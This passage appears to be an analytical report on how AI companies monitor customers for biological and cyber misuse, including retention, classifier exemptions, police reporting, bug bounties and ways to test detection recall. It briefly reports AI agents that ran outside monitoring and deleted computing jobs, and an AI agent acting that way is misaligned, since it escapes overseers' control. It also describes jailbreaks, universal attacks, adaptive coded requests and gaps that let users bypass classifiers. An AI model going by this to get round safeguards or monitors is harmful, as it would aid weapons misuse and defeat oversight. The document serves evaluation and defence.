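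The title of Willing's article overstates this change. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum retention period for every Fable and Mythos model. The exemption covers eligible customers' internal use of Fable, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Real-time classifiers still screen these customers' traffic. But if Anthropic was right in August that retention was essential, it is now less likely to detect an attack spread over several requests from an exempt business. The risk may be small, because Anthropic knows who these customers are, but stolen business accounts were one of its reasons for wanting stored data.

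### Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, keeps conversations in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated software examines related interactions together. If it detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert. The customer can then share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal a penalty.

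Anthropic's version also lets businesses keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Its software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. More than 100 businesses helped design the system. Many wanted to do the reviews themselves because they handle confidential legal or medical material that outsiders may not be allowed to read.

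The customer decides which people can see the conversations, but they still exist for a time and software still reads them. Anthropic therefore overstates the result in calling it "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)".

Both systems should work well against a dishonest employee or someone using stolen credentials, because the business will want to stop them. They are much weaker if the business itself is responsible for the misuse. A front company developing a weapon would receive the alert about its own work and have no reason to investigate it. OpenAI would know that the software had detected a the type of risk, such as a severe biological one, but would have to decide whether to ban the company without reading the evidence. Any conversation that the company supplied in an appeal would come from the party under suspicion.

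If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can stop offering such a customer zero retention on particular models. It can then store the content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, while the rest of the customer's traffic is unaffected. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which could give a customer hiding misuse time to move to another provider.

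### Trusted access for biology and cybersecurity

A company can also use what it knows about a customer to decide what the model may answer. OpenAI usually gives the public general explanations of dual-use biology but withholds step-by-step laboratory guidance. In June 2025, it said it was developing rules to give vetted institutions more helpful models for work on diagnostics, medical countermeasures and new testing methods.

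In February 2026, Anthropic described how it exempted some users from the real-time classifiers that block chemical and biological weapons content. Staff vetted applicants manually and required a legitimate business need. One major life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Excluding government customers, the remaining exemptions covered a few hundred users.

Until November 2025, Anthropic exempted whole organisations. Since then it has still reviewed a large organisation's security as a whole, but has exempted only individual employees who can show they need it. It also added a check on whether the organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This check matters more for catastrophic misuse than the security review does, because a laboratory can have excellent computer security and still do dangerous work.

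For US government users, Anthropic relies largely on the government's own vetting. It does not require the classifiers for Claude Gov when the product runs on isolated government networks. Users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to those networks. Anthropic notes that millions of people have such clearances, though far fewer would have any reason to ask about pathogens.

Anthropic still monitors exempt customers' use of the model and looks for their leaked API keys, including on criminal marketplaces. It judged it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption, either by passing the vetting or by stealing an exempt customer's key. If each of 10,000 exempt users had a hypothetical 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 10%. Anthropic expects to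 grant more exemptions, so the total risk could grow even if new users were as trustworthy as existing ones.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the most capable model, is available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The temporary offer of zero retention for Fable does not extend to Mythos, so these partners have less control over their data. Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity also generally requires participants to accept data retention.

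For the riskiest work, it is sensible to require data retention in exchange for exempting trusted users from a classifier. Once the classifier no longer blocks dangerous answers, stored conversations may be the main way to discover that a trusted user has started doing something other than the approved work. A pharmaceutical company may disagree, since those conversations could contain its most valuable research.

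### From a blocked answer to a police report

Companies have several possible responses to a flag, and the cost of a mistake rises with each.

| Response | Example | What an innocent user could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | A classifier stops a reply about a pathogen | One answer |
| Contact the user | Google emails a developer to ask about their project | Time spent explaining their work |
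| Restrict the account | Google temporarily limits access to the Gemini API | Some of the service |
| Suspend or ban | Google closes an account for serious violations | The whole service, and possibly other Google services |
| Tell the authorities | OpenAI refers a threat of violence to the police | Privacy, and possibly their reputation or liberty |

Contacting the user takes little effort and could resolve many doubtful cases. A virologist, for example, can name their institute and describe the project. Contacting them is a poor choice if the suspicion is serious, because a guilty user learns that the company has noticed them and can delete evidence or invent a cover story.

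The threshold for reporting a user to the police is much higher than the threshold for banning one. In a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said that a small trained team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer cases to the police if they involve "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations.

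The Tumbler Ridge shooting showed that a threshold like this can miss a future shooter. OpenAI later said it would now refer the shooter's first account to the police, which suggests that the company came to see the old threshold as too high.

Imminence is an even worse test for a biological weapon. Someone who is six months from producing one poses no immediate threat, but the police have the best chance of stopping them at that stage. By the time an attack is imminent, the user may no longer need the model. OpenAI has a separate standard for biology that does not require imminence. It says OpenAI may notify the police "in egregious cases", which is too vague for outsiders to predict when OpenAI would do so.

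A company could weigh the severity of the possible attack against the strength of the evidence, and report a possible mass-casualty plot earlier than a threat against one person. This would also lead to more reports about innocent people. In the earlier invented example with two automated checks, reporting every remaining flag would send the police about 12 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Human review before any report is therefore essential, and the report should include enough of the conversation for the police to form their own judgement.

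An AI company may also not know whom to tell. If a user works at a state laboratory, the local police answer to the government that may be running the programme. A report to a foreign intelligence service might be more useful, but it could put an innocent scientist in danger. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities but did not publicly identify the researchers.

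### The dispute over verification and reporting

Part of the biosecurity case for verification is that it helps scientists. A virologist cannot prove in a chat window that their work is legitimate, but an employer can vouch for them in advance. The virologist then gets fewer blocked answers, and the detector flags fewer innocent experts. Laboratories already limit who can handle dangerous pathogens. It is reasonable to ask for similar checks before a model gives detailed help with the same organisms, particularly since a mistake could contribute to a pandemic.

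Simon Wain-Hobson goes further, proposing that AI companies ban anyone who will not identify themselves. There is some case for requiring this of professional virologists, but it would be a heavy burden on everyone else, because most people who ask about a frightening disease do not plan to work on it.

Verification also establishes a person's identity more reliably than the purpose of their work. A scientist at Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organisation, could have proved their identity and employment, and their employer would have vouched for them. Vetting should therefore work better against an impostor or someone with no laboratory than against a state programme with respectable institutions.

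The strongest civil-liberties objection is that the checks favour people with the right employer and nationality. A large company can assign staff to a security review, but a small university laboratory may have no one to do it. Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve presumably cannot apply at all, whatever their work.

Excluding these scientists can also make detection worse. When honest researchers turn to reseller relays, relay use becomes weaker evidence of wrongdoing, and weapons developers have more people to hide among. Vetting individual scientists in excluded countries could reduce this problem, but it would be difficult because the institutions best placed to vouch for them might be the ones Anthropic distrusts. It would also have to comply with trade controls.

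Identity checks and stored conversations can also discourage legitimate questions. A journalist investigating a weapons programme, a patient with an infectious disease, or an employee who suspects their laboratory is breaking safety rules may not want their questions linked to their name. This effect is hard to measure because questions that people decide not to ask leave no record. Supporters of retention can fairly argue that storing conversations is a modest intrusion if nobody reads them and the company deletes them after 30 days. This argument is weaker for people in fields that classifiers often flag, because Anthropic may keep their flagged conversations for two years.

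Police often need a judge's approval to search someone's private papers, but an AI company can scan every conversation under its own terms of service and voluntarily report what it finds to them. If governments came to rely on these reports, they would gain much of the benefit of mass surveillance without having to justify each search. The company also has an incentive to report too much, because the public is more likely to blame it for a missed attack than for an unnecessary police visit.

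Few people would want a company to stay quiet about a credible plan for mass murder. The disagreement is mainly about ambiguous cases, such as a scientist who hides their location while studying a dangerous virus. The civil-liberties argument against reporting is stronger in these cases, because the evidence supports closer monitoring or a request for verification much better than it supports an accusation.

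A company could tell users which kinds of evidence lead to a report, require two people to approve each report, and publish how many it makes each year. It could also let an independent body hear appeals against bans and failed identity checks. Clear rules like these would help innocent scientists know what to expect and how to challenge a mistake. Weapons developers would learn little from the rules, which need not reveal the classifiers' thresholds.

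## Missed cases and how detection can be tested

A company could publish every ban and every police report without revealing how many dangerous users it had missed. Calculating recall requires the total number of harmful cases, and ban counts leave out the ones nobody noticed.

Suppose a company correctly bans 50 people for seeking help with weapons in one year and 100 in the next. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

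| | People misusing the service | Recall | Banned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| Second year, better detection | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Second year, more misuse | 400 | 25% | 100 | 300 |
| Second year, much more misuse and worse detection | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

The company would see 100 bans in all three versions of the second year. Anthropic's total bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but that rise alone does not show whether misuse increased or detection improved.

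Comparing two detectors can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detector finds 40 confirmed cases and another finds 30, with 20 cases in common. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so its 30 cases may be half of a total of 60. Together they found 50, which would leave about ten missed. The estimate assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both tend to miss careful people, the true number of missed cases will be higher.

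### How companies learn what they missed

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so a count of flags from these platforms would have been zero whatever the contractors had asked.

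Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people sent during this period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

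This is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the 378. Anthropic accepts that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors, and that person's requests for weapons advice would have looked like part of the job. The search would also have missed any dangerous request that Sonnet 5 did not recognise.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that a failure like this is serious whatever the later review found. That seems right, particularly since the review was possible only because Anthropic had kept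 the transcripts.

Companies sometimes learn of failures from outsiders. In April 2026, a tip from outside the company led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an API key and used models they were not supposed to have, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this means of access had been open for several weeks. The length of that period is a better indication of Anthropic's ability to detect the problem than the speed of its response.

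Visible damage can also reveal what monitoring missed. ai.rud.is describes AI agents that were working for an Anthropic employee outside the company's monitoring. Staff discovered them because one had deleted many computing jobs. Similarly, OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after the attack. A biological weapons project might produce neither a tip nor visible damage until someone released the weapon.

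### Four sources of evidence

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test sets | Recall and false positive rate on examples with known answers | Recall on requests unlike those examples |
| Expert red-teaming | That a particular way past the safeguards exists, and how much effort it took to find | That no other way exists, or how often real attackers use one |
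| Planted test accounts | Whether the whole process, from flag to ban, finds users whose purpose the evaluator knows | Whether it finds attackers who behave differently from the testers |
| Published investigations | That the company found some concerning use | How much concerning use there was, or what share the company found |

A labelled test set is the easiest way to measure recall, but the result depends on who wrote the examples. The test also becomes less informative once a company has retrained its detector on the examples it missed, because a better score may not mean that the detector is better at recognising unfamiliar requests.

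Red-teaming can find weaknesses that a test set's designers did not think of. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk, so the number of failures depended heavily on whether the testers or OpenAI defined a failure. OpenAI fixed the problem in each of the 16 submissions or decided that its rules allowed the content.

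The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards over four rounds of testing and repairs. A universal attack works across many questions. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's detailed policies, which helped them find weaknesses that would be harder for an ordinary attacker to find. OpenAI patched all seven, but that does not show how many others remained.

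Planted accounts test more of the process, including whether staff review a flag and recognise what they are reading. OpenAI's two-day test of its enforcement process was similar, but planted accounts would also behave like ordinary customers most of the time.

### Anthropic's bug bounty

In February 2026, Anthropic described a bug bounty programme in which approved participants try to get a model to answer eight prohibited biology questions. An automated system judges whether the answers are informative. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for less general ones. The programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

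By February, the bounty and other outside testing had found several jailbreaks, but Anthropic knew of no universal one that people could easily find online. This was better than its 2025 prediction that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available for up to one day in every five to ten. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse.

Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks, though fixes took longer than it had hoped. Anthropic notes that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may also stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported. The overlap also makes it more likely that an attacker will independently find a known weakness before Anthropic fixes it.

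The bounty tests the classifiers much better than it tests investigators. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and use special accounts on which Anthropic expects attacks, so the company learns whether they can get past the classifiers, but not whether its staff would have noticed a stranger doing the same. Someone who wants a weapon also has little reason to report a working jailbreak. Anthropic looks for signs that jailbreaks are worth more on criminal markets than the bounty pays, since this would weaken the programme.

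The August 2026 risk report makes the February results less reassuring. While bounty participants were trying to defeat the classifiers, around 50,000 contractors had access to models without them. A bounty can show that a classifier is hard to beat, but it doesn't test whether the classifier is running everywhere it should be.

Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all bounty participants combined. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this as one of the measures the company wants in place before AI can greatly speed up AI research. A stronger internal team could find flaws sooner, but outsiders would still be useful for questioning assumptions that the company's staff share.

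### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent tests that represent the misuse of interest, and the detector catches every one. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a detector misses none of its test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 tests and no misses, the bound is about 1%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, the detector would catch all 300 cases less than 5% of the time. A single miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

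The rule also shows that Anthropic could learn little from reading 30 of its contractors' 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no clear misuse in 30 gives an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of misuse, so roughly 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning. Even this bound assumes that the readers would have recognised a malicious tester.

Tests must also be independent. If an evaluator writes 30 weapons projects and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30. The upper bound would then be closer to 10% than 1%.

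An adaptive attacker, who changes approach after each failure, breaks the assumption that the tests are representative. For example, a detector might catch every request in plain language but miss every request written in a certain code. An evaluator who tests 300 plain requests will find no misses, and the 1% bound will be correct for plain requests. But an attacker who discovers the code can use it every time, and the detector will miss 100% of those requests.

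Evaluators can still measure how much work it takes to find such a weakness. They could record the hours spent, the number of accounts banned before the attack worked, and how useful the model's answers were once it did. An attacker who loses 20 accounts before finding a jailbreak gives the company 20 chances to identify them, which a miss rate for individual prompts does not capture.

Any test result also applies only to the version tested. Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly and generally runs a new bounty before introducing a major change. An outside evaluator would also need to repeat its tests, especially after a change meant to reduce computing costs or wrongful refusals.

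### The September 2026 threat report as evidence

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is good evidence that some people used Claude for concerning purposes and that the company found them. Outsiders can compare some of the cyber cases with other companies' findings, but they can check much less about the biological cases.

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate how much misuse comes from governments or how often it involves biology. If the cases are unusually sophisticated, that may reflect what the company thought was worth publishing.

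Anthropic describes five biological cases in the report but does not say how many suspicious accounts it investigated and cleared, or how many similar cases it left out. It also cannot say how many it missed. The five cases could be nearly all the concerning biological research on Claude during those months, or a small fraction of it.

Anthropic also judged its own findings, including how concerning each case was and how much Claude had contributed. It may have an incentive both to emphasise threats that justify its safeguards and to play down its failures. The report is more credible because it includes some embarrassing failures, such as biological work that continued after a ban. Similarly, thezvi found the August risk report mildly reassuring because it disclosed alarming incidents, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst ones.

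Future reports would be much more useful if companies gave the dates of the first relevant activity, the first flag and the ban for each case, and said whether the investigation began with their own tools or an outside tip. They could also publish how many investigations ended without action.

Cases that begin with an outside tip are especially useful for testing detection because the company can check whether its own tools had already flagged the account. If the tools had flagged six of ten confirmed cases, estimated recall would be 60% for the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice. With only ten cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%.

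### Tests for an outside evaluator

US Representative Casar's office wrote a letter criticising Anthropic for withholding the logs of three incidents from its own model evaluations. The office argued that without the logs, nobody outside the company could assess Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Logs are harder to share when they contain customers' private conversations, but an evaluator can learn a lot from conversations it has written itself.

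The most informative test would use planted accounts. An evaluator could open 60 accounts through the normal sign-up process, with varied locations and payment methods. Half would imitate a weapons project over several months, and the other half would do legitimate research that uses similar vocabulary. All would also ask about everyday things like recipes and emails. Biosecurity specialists would have to design the imitation projects to look realistic without producing usable instructions.

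The company's investigators would not know which accounts were planted. Afterwards, the company would disclose the flags, reviews and bans for those 60 accounts only. The evaluator could then calculate recall for whole projects, the time to detection and the number of legitimate researchers wrongly banned. If the company caught all 30 imitation projects, the upper bound on its miss rate for projects like these would be about 10%. A few trusted people at the company would need a sealed list of the accounts so they could stop a false report to the police.

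Testing every route to the model would take much less work. The evaluator would first list all the ways people can use the model, including contractor platforms and accounts exempt from classifiers, then send known test prompts through each one and check that the flags reached the log and the review queue. Anthropic already compares blocking across three companies' services, but it had overlooked the contractor platforms. If those platforms had been on the list, a weekly check could have found the gap within days instead of eleven months.

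Evaluators should also follow **planted conversations through each stage of review**, because a later stage can discard what an earlier one found. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, a second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it removed most of the true positives, according to thezvi. Placing invented conversations in the human reviewers' queue would show whether people make similar mistakes.

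Access to classifier scores would make these tests more efficient. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave testers from the two government bodies direct access to the scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Sharing the scores for an evaluator's own prompts doesn't expose any information about other users.

When an evaluator finds a new jailbreak, the company could also run **an automated search of its stored conversations** and tell the evaluator only how many accounts had already used the jailbreak. The count would be a minimum for the real cases the detector had missed. Company staff might need to read the matching conversations, but the evaluator would not. The search would not cover customers with zero data retention or conversations the company had already deleted.

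The evaluator should choose the tests and be free to publish an unfavourable result, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. This has precedents in related areas. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also concluded that part of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

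Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested one when Anthropic published the August report. Reviewing a report alone would be useful, but it might not have uncovered the contractor gap, because the February report did not mention the platforms involved.
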